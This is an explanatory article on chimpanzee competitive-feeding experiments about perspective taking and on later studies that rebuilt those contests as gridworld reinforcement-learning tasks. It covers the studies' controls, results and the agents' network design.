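# Chimpanzee food-competition tests rebuilt for reinforcement-learning agents

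## What did the chimpanzee food-competition experiments do and find?

Competitive feeding experiments test what one animal understands about another. Two chimpanzees from the same group wait in cages on opposite sides of a middle room. A person puts two pieces of fruit on the floor between them, one in the open and one behind a small barrier. The dominant chimpanzee, which wins any direct contest between the two for food, can see only the piece in the open. The subordinate can see both. If the subordinate takes account of what the dominant can see, it should head for the piece behind the barrier when its door opens.

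The research goes back to 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Krupenye and Call, in *Theory of mind in animals*, define theory of mind as the ability to ascribe mental states, such as desires and beliefs, to others. Psychologists divide one part of it, perspective taking, into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another individual can see an object, and level 2 is working out how the object looks from that individual's position. A chimpanzee needs only level 1 for the food contest.

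More recently, researchers have rebuilt the contest in small simulated worlds and trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, to play the subordinate. The simulations keep the basic layout of the animal experiments, and the long dispute about what success in those experiments means applies to them too.

### What the dominant can see

Most laboratory tests before 2000 found no evidence that chimpanzees understand what others can see. Given a choice of two people to beg from, chimpanzees preferred one who faced them to one who had turned away, but they begged as readily from a person with a bucket over the head as from one who could see them. Most also failed to use a person's gaze to find food in a row of containers. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that the tests were at fault, because chimpanzees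 compete with their groupmates for nearly all the food that one animal can keep to itself, and a human who helpfully points out food is unfamiliar to them. A contest between two chimpanzees seemed a fairer test, and it needed no training.

The first such contests appear in Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. Ten chimpanzees took part. Nine of them served as subordinates, in 27 pairs, according to Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, who later repeated the work. Dominants took virtually all the food that they could both see and reach easily. Subordinates did much better with food that only they could see. In the test with one piece behind an opaque barrier and one in the open, they took significantly more of the hidden pieces, with P < 0.01 in the figures of Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social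 cognition*. (P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the barrier in fact made no difference.)

A subordinate could get this result without understanding anything about seeing, by watching where the dominant went and going elsewhere. The experimenters therefore gave the subordinate a small head start so that it had to choose before the dominant came in, and on some trials they kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen. In another control, they put the food where only the dominant could see it and let the subordinate in. Subordinates chose at random, which suggests that the dominant's behavior didn't reveal the food's location. When the experimenters replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one, subordinates no longer preferred the food behind it, although Call points out that these animals had never encountered a transparent barrier while competing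 with another chimpanzee.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli first objected to one of the measures, which was the food the subordinate ended up with. A subordinate can get the piece behind the barrier simply because the dominant has taken the piece in the open and left. Only the subordinate's first move, before the dominant enters, bears on whether it considered what the dominant could see. The 2000 team had also recorded first moves, but two experimenters agreed on them after each trial, without video. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli filmed their trials and recorded which piece the subordinate first reached for and first touched. Their animals often walked straight over one piece on the way to the dominant's door, and they did not want to count that as a choice.

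The eight experiments used seven adult chimpanzees at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Six could serve as subordinates, and the seventh, a male named Apollo, was dominant over all of them. The first two experiments repeated preliminary tests from 2000 and gave much the same results, but in these the hidden food was also physically easier for the subordinate to reach. The third repeated the barrier test itself, with 19 pairs. When subordinates got only one piece of food in a trial, it was significantly more often the hidden one (P < 0.02), as in the original test. But their first reaches showed no such preference, with three of the six subordinates favouring the hidden piece and three the visible one.

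Dominants had begun to look behind the barriers as soon as they entered, so in the fourth experiment the researchers built barriers that concealed the food better, added a decoy barrier, and gave the animals practice in which barriers never had food behind them. The fifth experiment addressed fear, because many subordinates had refused to move at all. Subordinates could now reach for the food through a hole in a transparent door, with the dominant unable to get at them. They responded on 97.2 per cent of trials but still showed no preference for the hidden piece in their first reaches. The advantage in food kept also weakened. It was of borderline significance in the fourth experiment and was not significant in the fifth.

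The sixth experiment tested perspective taking against a simpler explanation, which Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli call peripheral feeding. Low-ranking chimpanzees often eat along walls and beside structures, away from higher-ranking animals, so they might choose food next to a barrier whether or not the barrier hides it. The researchers compared four barriers: an opaque one in front of the food, one that covered half of it, a transparent one, and an opaque one turned sideways so that both animals could see the food fully. Perspective taking predicts a preference only for the fully hidden food, while peripheral feeding predicts an equally strong preference for the food beside the sideways barrier. The strongest preference was for the food beside the sideways barrier, though it narrowly missed significance (P = 0.057). The chimpanzees showed no reliable preference for the fully hidden food (P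 = 0.45).

The seventh experiment repeated the comparison and did not reproduce even the slight preference for the sideways barrier. In the eighth, the researchers put out a single piece of food and timed how long the subordinate took to move it. The times did not differ reliably between hidden food, food behind a clear barrier, food beside a structure and food in the open. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that their results supported neither account, and that the 2000 experiments had not shown that chimpanzees know what others see. An experiment with only six subordinates could easily miss a modest preference, but a strong one, like the one the original paper implied, should have appeared in at least one of the five tests that offered a choice between two pieces.

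The Louisiana arena was smaller than the original, measuring 2.6 by 1.8 metres instead of 3 by 3 metres. The pieces of food also lay closer together, because an early draft of the 2000 paper had given the wrong distance. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli reported this themselves but doubted that it mattered, since the original team had found effects with food only 50 centimetres apart in one of its tests.

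In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) tested a new set of chimpanzees and again found that subordinates preferred the piece of food that the dominant could not see, but whether they showed this preference depended on the space in which they competed. They suggest that space changes how intense the competition is, and therefore which strategy a subordinate adopts. If a subordinate can snatch either piece, or expects to lose both, the dominant's view makes no difference to what it should do. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, but Call and Tomasello also worked on the original experiments, and the explanation implies that the skill appears only under fairly particular conditions.

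### What the dominant has seen

In the 2001 experiments, Hare, Call and Tomasello tested whether a subordinate keeps track of what the dominant saw a few moments earlier, not just what it can see now. They describe this as knowing what the other knows, where "knows" means only that the other saw where the food went.

Nine subordinates took part in the first experiment, in 33 pairs. The middle cage now held two opaque cloth bags and one piece of fruit, always on the subordinate's side of a bag, so that the dominant could never see it from its own door. What varied was the dominant's experience while an experimenter hid the fruit:

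- An uninformed dominant sat behind a closed door throughout and never saw the fruit go in.
- A misinformed dominant watched the fruit go behind one bag. Its door then closed, and the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other bag.

Each of these conditions had a control in which the dominant watched everything, including any move. The subordinate always saw the whole procedure and could see whether the dominant's door was open. In every condition, the experimenters shut the dominant's door before letting the subordinate in and kept it shut until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage. The subordinate therefore always faced the same scene of two bags, one piece of fruit and a closed door when it chose, so any difference in its behaviour had to come from what it remembered. Each pair did four trials in each condition. The experimenters mixed in extra trials with fruit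 in the open and no head start, so that subordinates could not count on reaching the fruit first.

In the second experiment, each of eight subordinates watched as a dominant saw food being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left that dominant in place or replaced it with another that had seen nothing, then showed the subordinate which animal it now faced. The third experiment used two pieces of fruit. The dominant had seen where one was but had not seen the other being placed or moved.

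| Comparison | Food obtained by the subordinate | Subordinate's willingness to approach |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed against informed dominant | More, P < 0.01 | Greater, P < 0.01 |
| Misinformed against informed dominant | More, P < 0.01 | Greater, not significant (P = 0.109) |
| New dominant against the one that watched | More, P < 0.01 | Greater, not significant |
| Two pieces, one unknown to the dominant | No significant preference for the unknown piece | No significant difference |

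The result for the uninformed dominant is the best supported because both measures agree. Some subordinates facing an informed dominant stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, although nothing blocked their way. Hare and colleagues found no sign of learning over the four sessions. Dominants also came in about equally often in every condition, so subordinates had no chance to learn that an uninformed dominant stays away.

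The evidence from the misinformed condition is weaker than the food column suggests. Six of seven subordinates held back more often when the dominant was informed, but with so few animals the difference was not statistically significant. The food measure is open to the same objection that Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli raised about the 2000 tests, because a misinformed dominant has reason to search behind the wrong bag and so leave the fruit to the subordinate, whatever the subordinate understands. The 2001 paper's reply to a rival explanation, that a dominant puts the subordinate off by looking threatening while it watches food being hidden, depends on this measure. The reply is that subordinates saw the dominant watching in both the misinformed condition and its control, yet got more food in the misinformed one.

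Switching the dominant gives better evidence that the subordinates were not simply responding to the hiding procedure, because the doors opened and closed in the same order whether or not the dominant was switched. Only the competitor differed. Two subordinates that had not been in the first experiment showed the same preference.

When there were two pieces of fruit, subordinates took the piece that the dominant had seen about as readily as the other. The design may have been at fault, because eight of the ten dominants had by then begun to follow the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. They did this on 34 per cent of all trials, and when they did, it made little difference which piece the subordinate picked. Hare and colleagues also acknowledged that two pieces might be too many to keep track of, and they left a sound version of the two-piece test to future work.

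The researchers drew a modest conclusion from the three experiments, arguing that chimpanzees are capable of level 1 perspective taking but not level 2. In their account, a chimpanzee might note what its competitor sees while the food is being hidden and later "rewind the tape", acting as if the competitor were looking at that scene now.

### Ignorance and false belief

A false belief is one that does not match the world, such as still expecting food in a place after someone has removed it. The misinformed dominants in the 2001 study presumably had a false belief, but their subordinates did not need to understand it. A subordinate that noticed only that the dominant had missed the final hiding place would go for the fruit in both the uninformed and misinformed conditions. To show that it understands false belief, an animal has to predict the particular mistake its competitor will make and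 benefit from predicting it.

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, designed a game to distinguish understanding what others know from understanding what they believe. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a sliding table with three opaque cups on it. An experimenter put food in two of the cups. The subject saw both pieces go in, but the competitor saw only one. The chimpanzees then took turns choosing, and neither could see the other's first choice. A competitor that chose first would probably take the piece it had seen, so a subject that chose second did best to pick the other one. A subject that chose first had no such reason to prefer that piece.

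When they chose second rather than first, the ten chimpanzees were significantly more likely to pick the piece that only they had seen (P = 0.007). This counts against a rule sceptics could still propose after 2001, that a chimpanzee avoids any food a dominant has looked at in a given place. A chimpanzee following that rule would avoid the competitor's piece just as much when choosing first.

In the second study, the experimenter tricked the competitor by pretending to put the food in one cup while putting it in another. The subject saw the trick and could have used it to predict the competitor's mistake. Six-year-old children succeeded in both studies, but the chimpanzees succeeded only when the competitor was ignorant, not when it had a false belief. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded more generally that chimpanzees understand others in terms of perceptions and goals, but that there was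 no evidence so far that they understand false beliefs. Krupenye and Call list several such failures, including the 2001 experiments.

Later work with a different measure has complicated that verdict. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action…*, recorded where apes looked while they watched a video. According to Science Focus' *Great apes understand others' point of view*, some apes had first had experience with an opaque barrier and others with a see-through one, and the barrier in the video looked identical to both groups. In the video, somebody removed an object from a box while another person was behind the barrier. Apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked longer at the box where the object had been, as if they expected the person to search there, while apes with experience of the see-through barrier favoured no particular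 place. Both groups watched the same video, so the person's visible behaviour can't explain the difference.

The apes in this study had nothing to win or lose, and looking towards a place is a smaller achievement than using the same expectation to choose food. Chimpanzees do fairly well against a competitor that knows less than they do. But they have failed to exploit a competitor's false belief when food depended on it, although where they look suggests that they may anticipate such mistakes. Some researchers hold that visible cues, such as which way a competitor faces, could explain even the successes.

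### How a network learns to play the subordinate

The simulated contests replace the cages with a gridworld, a grid of square cells that can contain agents, walls and food. An agent is a program that selects actions. At each step, it receives an observation, such as the contents of the cells it can currently see, and selects an action from a short list, such as turning left or moving forward. The simulation then updates the world and returns a reward, a number that the designers have assigned to certain outcomes. For example, reaching the food might add 1 point, and running into the dominant might subtract 1 point.

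The agent's policy is its rule for getting from observations to actions. In symbols, π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when its observation is o. Here the policy is a neural network, which at first acts more or less at random. Reinforcement learning is a way of improving it by trial and error. The agent plays a great many contests, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the numbers in the network so that actions which tended to lead to high reward become more likely. The quantity to increase is usually the discounted sum of rewards,

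r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often close to 1, and it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. If it reaches the food after twenty steps, the training procedure has to work out from many such runs whether the turn at step three helped.

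An observation usually shows only part of the world, and a network that reacts only to the current observation can't use earlier ones. In the 2001 experiments, the scene at the moment of choice was the same in every condition, so such a network would respond the same way in all of them. A simulated subordinate therefore needs some form of memory, such as a network that carries part of its internal activity from one step to the next.

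Supervised learning trains a network on examples with known answers. A network might receive the record of a contest up to the moment when the doors open and have to predict which piece of food the dominant will approach. Training compares the prediction with what the dominant did and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This network learns to predict a contest without taking part in it, whereas a network trained by reinforcement has to act and learns from the results. A network could become good at one of these tasks and still be useless at the other.

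With either method, researchers want to test generalisation, which is correct performance in kinds of situation that were absent from training. A network that has played a million contests may have learned any pattern that happened to earn reward. The chimpanzees had lived in groups for years before their tests, and nobody can say exactly what they had learned from that experience. But an experimenter chooses every contest a network trains on, and can leave out a whole class of contests and then test the network on them.

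## How was the contest rebuilt for a reinforcement-learning agent, and how well did the agent do?

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) were the first to train a neural network as the subordinate. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* kept one question from the chimpanzee tests, whether the dominant can see the food, and removed almost everything else. The best agent took the food about 93 per cent of the time when the dominant could not see it, and left it alone more than 99 per cent of the time when the dominant could. Other versions of the agent, which used a different format for the scene or the moves, did worse.

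Two members of the group, Aru and Vicente, had already explained the choice of contest in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018). They chose it because it doesn't depend on language, as the classic human tests do, and because its goal, getting food, is easy to turn into a number. They also saw drawbacks. People don't naturally compete for food in this way, so there are no human results to compare with. It is also hard to record from the brain of an awake chimpanzee, so nobody can check whether a network and a chimpanzee arrive at the same choice by similar steps.

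### A first attempt with walls and a moving dominant

The group needed a simulated world in which agents see only part of their surroundings, so they wrote the Artificial Primate Environment Simulator, described in *APES* (Labash, Tampuu and colleagues, 2018). Its walls block movement and sight, while its water blocks only movement, like the transparent barriers in the chimpanzee tests. At every step, the simulator works out which cells an agent can see, based on the agent's position and direction, the width and range of its vision, and any obstacles in the way. It also includes two controllers for agents that do not learn. One moves at random, and the other explores until food comes into view and then takes the shortest path to it.

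Labash's master's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Solve Perspective-Taking Task* (2017), used an early version of this simulator for a contest closer to the original. The contest included a wall four cells long, and the dominant used the second controller, so it raced for any food it saw. The subordinate earned 1,000 points for food and lost 100 whenever it came within one or two cells of the dominant. Labash trained the subordinate first to find food alone and later with the dominant present. Even the best networks got the food in only about 40 per cent of contests against the dominant.

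Labash then tested 614 networks, two from each of 307 training runs, on twelve fixed layouts in which the dominant stood still. Eleven networks passed. The one chosen for closer study approached the food when the dominant was in plain view but could not see the food, and stayed away when the dominant could see both the food and the subordinate. But with so many networks, a few might have passed by luck, and in some layouts a subordinate passed merely by not reaching the food. In several of those layouts, the chosen network just moved in a loop.

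The rewards were also poorly suited to the question. The subordinate lost points for being near the dominant, regardless of what the dominant could see, so the dominant's view mattered only indirectly, because it tended to go after visible food. The network had no memory. The thesis suggested, among other changes, adding a memory and punishing the subordinate for eating food in the dominant's view, and the 2020 study did both.

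### The world and its rewards

The new world contains one subordinate, one dominant and one piece of food, with no walls. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts the dominant and the food in different cells of a 5 × 5 area, chosen at random. The subordinate starts somewhere in the leftmost column, facing east, towards them. Both agents have long-range vision and a field of view of 180 degrees, so each sees the half of the world in front of it. The dominant does nothing at all. It never moves or eats, and its only role is to determine what the food is worth:

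- Eating food outside the dominant's view earns 1,000 points.
- Eating food within the dominant's view costs 1,000 points.
- Every step costs 0.1 points.

An episode ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps. A subordinate that leaves the food alone therefore loses 10 points in total, very little compared with the other amounts.

Without walls, whether the dominant sees the food comes down to a short calculation. Let **p** be the dominant's position, **f** the position of the food, and **h** an arrow one cell long in the direction the dominant faces. The dominant sees the food when

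**h** · (**f** − **p**) ≥ 0

that is, when the food isn't behind it. (Cells exactly level with the dominant lie on the edge of its field of view, and if the simulator leaves them out, ≥ becomes >.) Suppose the dominant is in column 6 and faces east, and the food is in column 4. The calculation gives 4 − 6 = −2, so the food is behind the dominant and worth 1,000 points. If the dominant turns to face west, the same food costs 1,000. The subordinate has to combine the dominant's position, the dominant's heading and the position of the food, because no two of them are enough in general.

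### The network and its training

The network receives the scene as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the food and another marks the dominant. A third shows which cells the subordinate can see, so the network can distinguish an empty cell from one out of view. Some versions of the agent also receive a grid marking the subordinate's own position. The network receives the dominant's heading separately as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0.

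The designers made the task easier by giving the agent the dominant's heading directly, already separated from everything else. A chimpanzee has to work out which way another animal is facing by looking at it. Aru and Vicente argue that inborn biases towards faces and eyes help human infants with such things, and that artificial agents may need something similar.

The information then passes through the network in four stages:

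1. A convolutional layer moves six small filters, each covering 3 × 3 cells, across the grids. Each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs.
2. The headings join the result, and everything goes through two layers of 32 units, in which every unit receives input from the whole of the previous layer.
3. A memory layer of 128 units, of a type called long short-term memory or LSTM, keeps track of earlier steps. The subordinate needs this because the food and the dominant can disappear from view when it turns.
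4. Two outputs estimate how good the present situation is and how the possible actions compare.

The last stage produces a number Q(s, a) for each action, which is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. Researchers call this arrangement a dueling Q-network, because it builds Q from two separate estimates:

Q(s, a; θ) = V(s; θ_V) + [A(s, a; θ_A) − max A(s, a′; θ_A)]

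V is the value of the situation, A is the advantage of an action, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, of which θ_V and θ_A are the parts used to estimate V and A. The maximum is over all available actions a′. For the best action the bracket is zero, so its Q equals V, and every other action has a lower Q. If V is 900 and the advantage is 3 for moving forward and 1 for standing still, then Q is 900 for moving forward and 898 for standing still. Far from the food, most actions are worth nearly the same, so it helps to learn that shared value once rather than separately for each action.

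Training makes the estimates at successive steps agree. Suppose the subordinate takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′. Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Stepping onto unseen food is worth about 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value in Labash's thesis, the right move one step earlier is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 989.9. In this way value spreads backwards from the food, one step at a time. To keep the target steady, the procedure calculates it with a second copy of the network, θ⁻, which follows the first slowly: θ⁻ becomes τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻, where τ is the fraction copied at each update.

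The subordinate usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it moves at random so that it also tries actions with a low current Q. At first all its moves were random, and the share of random moves fell to one in ten over the first three-quarters of training. Training lasted 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, since no episode is longer than 100 steps.

### Seeing the scene from a body or on a map

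Labash and colleagues were more interested in which way of presenting the scene made the task easier to learn than in whether an agent could learn it at all. In egocentric coding, positions are relative to the subordinate, which is always at the centre of its own view, facing forward, so the whole scene turns around it when it turns. In allocentric coding, positions refer to a fixed map seen from above, so when the subordinate turns, little changes except its heading.

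There was reason to expect the map to help, because taking another's perspective seems to require setting aside one's own, and mammals' brains convert what the animal sees into a map-like form in areas such as the hippocampus. An egocentric view needs a larger grid of inputs, 11 × 21 for a world of 11 × 11 cells, because the world may lie entirely to the agent's left or right. The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by giving the allocentric agents a world of 13 × 13 cells, so that both kinds of network had the same number of adjustable weights, and by matching the average distance from the subordinate's starting place to the food.

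In the first experiment, the network made no moves. The researchers removed its memory layer and used supervised learning to train it to classify, from the opening scene, whether the dominant could see the food. They held back a fifth of the possible scenes to check accuracy, and averaged the results over 20 networks with different random starting weights. With allocentric input, accuracy passed 90 per cent after four epochs (passes through the training examples) and was close to perfect by the twentieth. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83 per cent after 20 epochs.

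Part of this advantage probably comes from how the scenes differ. The dominant's position, the food's position and the dominant's heading can combine in 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 ways, and each combination appears with the subordinate in every possible starting row. On the fixed map, the subordinate's row doesn't change where the dominant and the food appear. If the researchers chose the held-back scenes at random, practically every combination in them was also in the training set, with the subordinate in another row. An allocentric network could therefore do very well by memorising 2,400 answers and ignoring the subordinate's position. The egocentric network had more to learn, because each combination shifts sideways across its input when the subordinate's row changes.

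In the second experiment, the agents had to learn the whole task by reinforcement, and the researchers varied the actions as well as the vision. Egocentric actions are forward, backward, left and right, and allocentric ones are north, south, east and west. Both sets include staying put, and after every move the agent faces the direction it moved. Combining the two kinds of vision with the two kinds of action gives four agents, each trained from seven different random starts.

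The order now reversed, and only the agent with both egocentric vision and egocentric action learned the task well. Tested from every possible starting layout, it took 93.38 per cent of the safe food and avoided 99.3 per cent of the unsafe food. The fully allocentric agent took 78.49 per cent of the safe food and avoided 95.89 per cent of the unsafe food, and the agent with allocentric vision and egocentric action did about as well. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric action was by far the worst, taking 32.59 per cent of the safe food.

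Labash and colleagues explain the reversal by what an agent has to do once it has decided to eat. With egocentric vision and actions, food straight ahead always means "go forward" and food on the right always means "go right", so the picture alone determines the move. With egocentric vision but compass-direction actions, the same picture is ambiguous. An agent that sees food on its right should go east if it is facing north, but west if it is facing south. Egocentric input does not include the agent's heading, so the network has to track it from memory.

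An agent with a map and egocentric actions has the opposite problem. The map shows that the food is to the east, but the agent has to combine that with its own heading to choose among forward, backward, left and right.

This explanation fits the two mixed agents better than the fully allocentric one. If food lies to the fully allocentric agent's east on the map, "east" is the right move whichever way the agent faces, so its heading hardly matters. Its task may be harder because it must always compare its own position with the food's. When food is in a given cell of the map, the agent must move east if it is west of the food and west if it is east of the food. For the egocentric agent, the right move is always the same when food is in a given place in its view.

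Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could reliably detect whether the dominant saw the food in three of the four agents, so judging visibility was not usually the obstacle. The agents' performance also doesn't show that egocentric coding is better for taking perspectives in general. The food was always in view at the start, and Labash and colleagues compare the task to walking towards a building one can already see, for which a map is mostly a complication.

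### What the scores are worth in points

The two percentages for each agent are easier to compare as average rewards. Let u be the share of unseen food that an agent takes and v the share of seen food that it takes. If the dominant sees the food half the time, and step costs are too small to matter, the average reward per episode is

½ × 1,000 × u − ½ × 1,000 × v = 500(u − v)

For the best agent, u is 0.9338 and v is 0.007, which gives about 463 points.

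| Agent or rule | Unseen food taken | Seen food taken | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent | 100% | 0% | +500 |
| Egocentric vision and action | 93.38% | 0.7% | +463 |
| Allocentric vision and action | 78.49% | 4.11% | +372 |
| Egocentric vision, allocentric action | 32.59% | 0% at best | +163 at most |
| Always eat | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never eat | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Any agent that eats without regard to the dominant's view has u equal to v, so it averages zero however much it eats. To gain anything, an agent must distinguish safe food from unsafe food. The best agent got about 93 per cent of what was available.

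The assumption that the dominant sees the food half the time is only approximate. It sees the food in 58 per cent of the possible layouts if cells level with it count as seen, and in 42 per cent if they don't. "Always eat" would then average about −167 or +167 points respectively, and neither is close to the trained agents' scores.

Every agent with published figures for both taking and avoiding food did better at avoiding it. This is probably because taking food requires a correct decision and a successful walk, whereas an agent that gets lost, or circles for 100 steps, also counts as having avoided the food. An agent that never moved would score 100 per cent for avoidance, so the 93.38 per cent for taking food is better evidence of skill than the 99.3 per cent for avoiding it. The scoring can't explain the difference, because missing safe food is penalised as heavily as eating unsafe food.

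Neither number measures generalisation. The egocentric world has 26,400 possible starting layouts (the 2,400 combinations times 11 starting rows), and the agent trained on at least 200,000 episodes drawn from them, so it had started from each test layout at least seven times on average before the test.

### How far this is from the chimpanzee test

Labash and colleagues describe their setup as a very simplified version of perspective taking and do not claim that it explains how chimpanzees solve theirs. The main differences are these:

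- The agent practised the very task on which the researchers tested it, for hundreds of thousands of episodes. The chimpanzees had no training on theirs. Labash and colleagues call what their agents achieved "level 0" perspective taking, meaning level 1 behaviour after extensive training.
- There are no barriers. Food is out of the dominant's view only when it is behind the dominant's back, so the agent never has to consider what an object hides from a competitor that is looking the right way.
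- There is one piece of food instead of two, and the only choice is whether to eat it.
- What the dominant saw earlier makes no difference, because the reward depends only on its view when the subordinate eats. No dominant can be uninformed or misinformed as in 2001. The memory layer keeps track of what the subordinate has seen and is not there to follow the dominant's experience.
- The punishment comes from a rule in the program. The dominant cannot take the food, hesitate or fail to react, and it never gets there first, so the subordinate can take as long as it likes within its 100 steps.

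Because of the last difference, an agent could master the scoring rule without learning anything about how competitors behave. What the dominant sees matters to a chimpanzee because it affects what the dominant will do. The simulated dominant does nothing, and its view matters because the scoring rule refers to it.

Labash and colleagues hoped to see primates and trained agents compared directly on exactly the same task. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* now provides some of the means for testing the animals this way, by setting real chimpanzees against simulated rivals.

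### Putting back the barrier and the rivalry

*chimp-ai-nzee* (rey-allan, 2022), a small open-source project, restores the barrier and the second piece of food. The world is a 15 × 20 grid. In one version a barrier hides the left-hand piece from the dominant, and in the other both pieces are in the open. The subordinate receives a colour image of the part of the grid around it and can move in four directions or stay where it is. It earns 1 point for reaching the piece the dominant has not gone for, loses 1 point for reaching the one the dominant has gone for, and loses 0.1 points per step. The dominant is scripted to always go to the right-hand piece when the barrier is present and to pick a side at random when it is absent.

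rey-allan trained three agents for 100,000 steps each. The first practised on both versions. It always took the hidden piece when there was a barrier, but without one it always went right and so met the dominant about half the time. The second practised only with the barrier and learned to go left every time, which again worked only half the time once the barrier was gone. The third practised only without the barrier, and it succeeded in both versions. It had learned to hold back, watch which way the dominant was moving and go to the other piece.

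The third agent succeeded with a barrier it had never met in training, but it needed no understanding of barriers because it could respond to the dominant's movements. Hare and colleagues ruled out this strategy in 2000 by making subordinates choose before the dominant came in, a control the project lacks. Success in the barrier version also tells us little about the first two agents, because the hidden piece was always on the left. The dominant followed a scripted route that didn't depend on what it could see, so the barrier only signalled which script was running. rey-allan also concludes that the agent shows no theory of mind.

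In both simulations the designers decided in advance which agent was dominant. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead let rank develop among agents that were all learning. Their agents play Chicken, a game in which each of two players chooses "hawk" (insist) or "dove" (give way). Two doves get 0 points each, two hawks lose 10 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove loses 2. Each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, so a pair can settle into a stable pattern with either player dominant.

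Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents. Each episode paired agents at random, and an agent observed only which opponent it faced. Stable relationships formed in which one agent nearly always insisted and the other gave way. Which agents became dominant was arbitrary, and the 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Cycles would be far more common by chance, because six agents have 15 pairs and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of relationships, of which only 720, about 2 per cent, form a simple ranking from top to bottom.

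The rankings depended on the agents recognising one another. As the researchers replaced more of the opponents' identities with random ones, the differences in behaviour within pairs shrank. The agents enforced the order without a rule requiring it, because a subordinate that played hawk usually met another hawk and lost 10 points. The order could also persist after most of the agents were replaced. When the researchers put two experienced agents among four untrained ones, the newcomers arranged themselves largely as the agents they replaced had, with a median match of 80 per cent.

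This game has no food to find, no field of view and nothing to hide, so it can't test perspective taking. But it shows that a dominant agent that punishes doesn't have to be written into the program. Putting such agents in a contest with the simulator's walls and fields of view would come much closer to the chimpanzees' situation, in which a subordinate has reason to care about its rival's view because the rival acts on what it sees.

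No new reinforcement-learning version of the chimpanzee contest seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 apart from Standoff, a gridworld benchmark that includes competitors with missing or false information. The closest other work is *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026), in which two agents gather food on 11 × 11 grids and can see only two or five cells around them. One kind of agent has an extra network that estimates which goal its opponent is heading for and passes the estimate to the network that chooses its moves. The opponent is often out of view, so the agent has to rely on the estimate for what it can't observe. The extra network doesn't estimate what the opponent has or hasn't seen.

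## Did the agent take the dominant's perspective or follow a visibility cue?

Labash and colleagues' best agent ate most of the food that the dominant could not see and almost none of the food that the dominant could see. An agent could do this by working out what the dominant sees, or it could simply follow a visibility cue. A visibility cue is an observable fact, such as the dominant's position and heading, that predicts whether eating will be rewarded, and an agent can use it without considering what the dominant sees. Labash and colleagues write that their agents "used more simple cues" and do not claim that the agents reconstructed another agent's perspective.

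### One comparison for each heading

With a 180-degree view and no barriers, the dominant sees any food that isn't behind it. If it faces east, it can't see food to its west, so whether it sees the food depends only on which columns the dominant and the food are in.

Let the dominant be in column x_d and row y_d, and the food in column x_f and row y_f. Column numbers increase to the east and row numbers to the north. The subordinate starts each episode facing east, so each condition can also be stated simply from the subordinate's point of view.

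| Dominant faces | It sees the food when | From the subordinate's starting view |
|---|---|---|
| East | x_f ≥ x_d | The food is at least as far ahead as the dominant |
| West | x_f ≤ x_d | The food is no farther ahead than the dominant |
| North | y_f ≥ y_d | The food is at least as far to the left as the dominant |
| South | y_f ≤ y_d | The food is at least as far to the right as the dominant |

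The equals signs cover food exactly level with the dominant. Labash and colleagues give the angle of vision and name the algorithm that works out which cells an obstacle hides, but they don't say whether the simulator counts cells on the boundary as visible. This affects one layout in six, because four of the 24 cells open to the food are level with the dominant. The agent learned whichever convention the simulator uses. An agent that got the boundary wrong would have eaten 29 per cent of the seen food or left 29 per cent of the unseen food, while the best agent's corresponding error rates were below 1 and 7 per cent.

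An agent that always gave the more common answer would be correct in 58 per cent of layouts. A rule that uses only the heading, or only the two positions, can do no better. A rule that uses the heading and one of the positions can reach 77 per cent. The best agent behaved correctly in about 96 per cent of layouts, so it must have combined the heading and both positions.

Combining them takes very little machinery. A typical unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let e be 1 when the dominant faces east and 0 when it doesn't. Then a unit that computes

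max(0, x_f − x_d + 1 + 5(e − 1))

is active only if the dominant faces east and the food is level with it or farther east. With any other heading, the last term subtracts 5, which is enough to silence the unit because the two columns differ by at most 4. Three similar units deal with the other headings, and the dominant sees the food exactly when one of the four is active. The trained network has two layers of 32 units in which to learn something of this kind.

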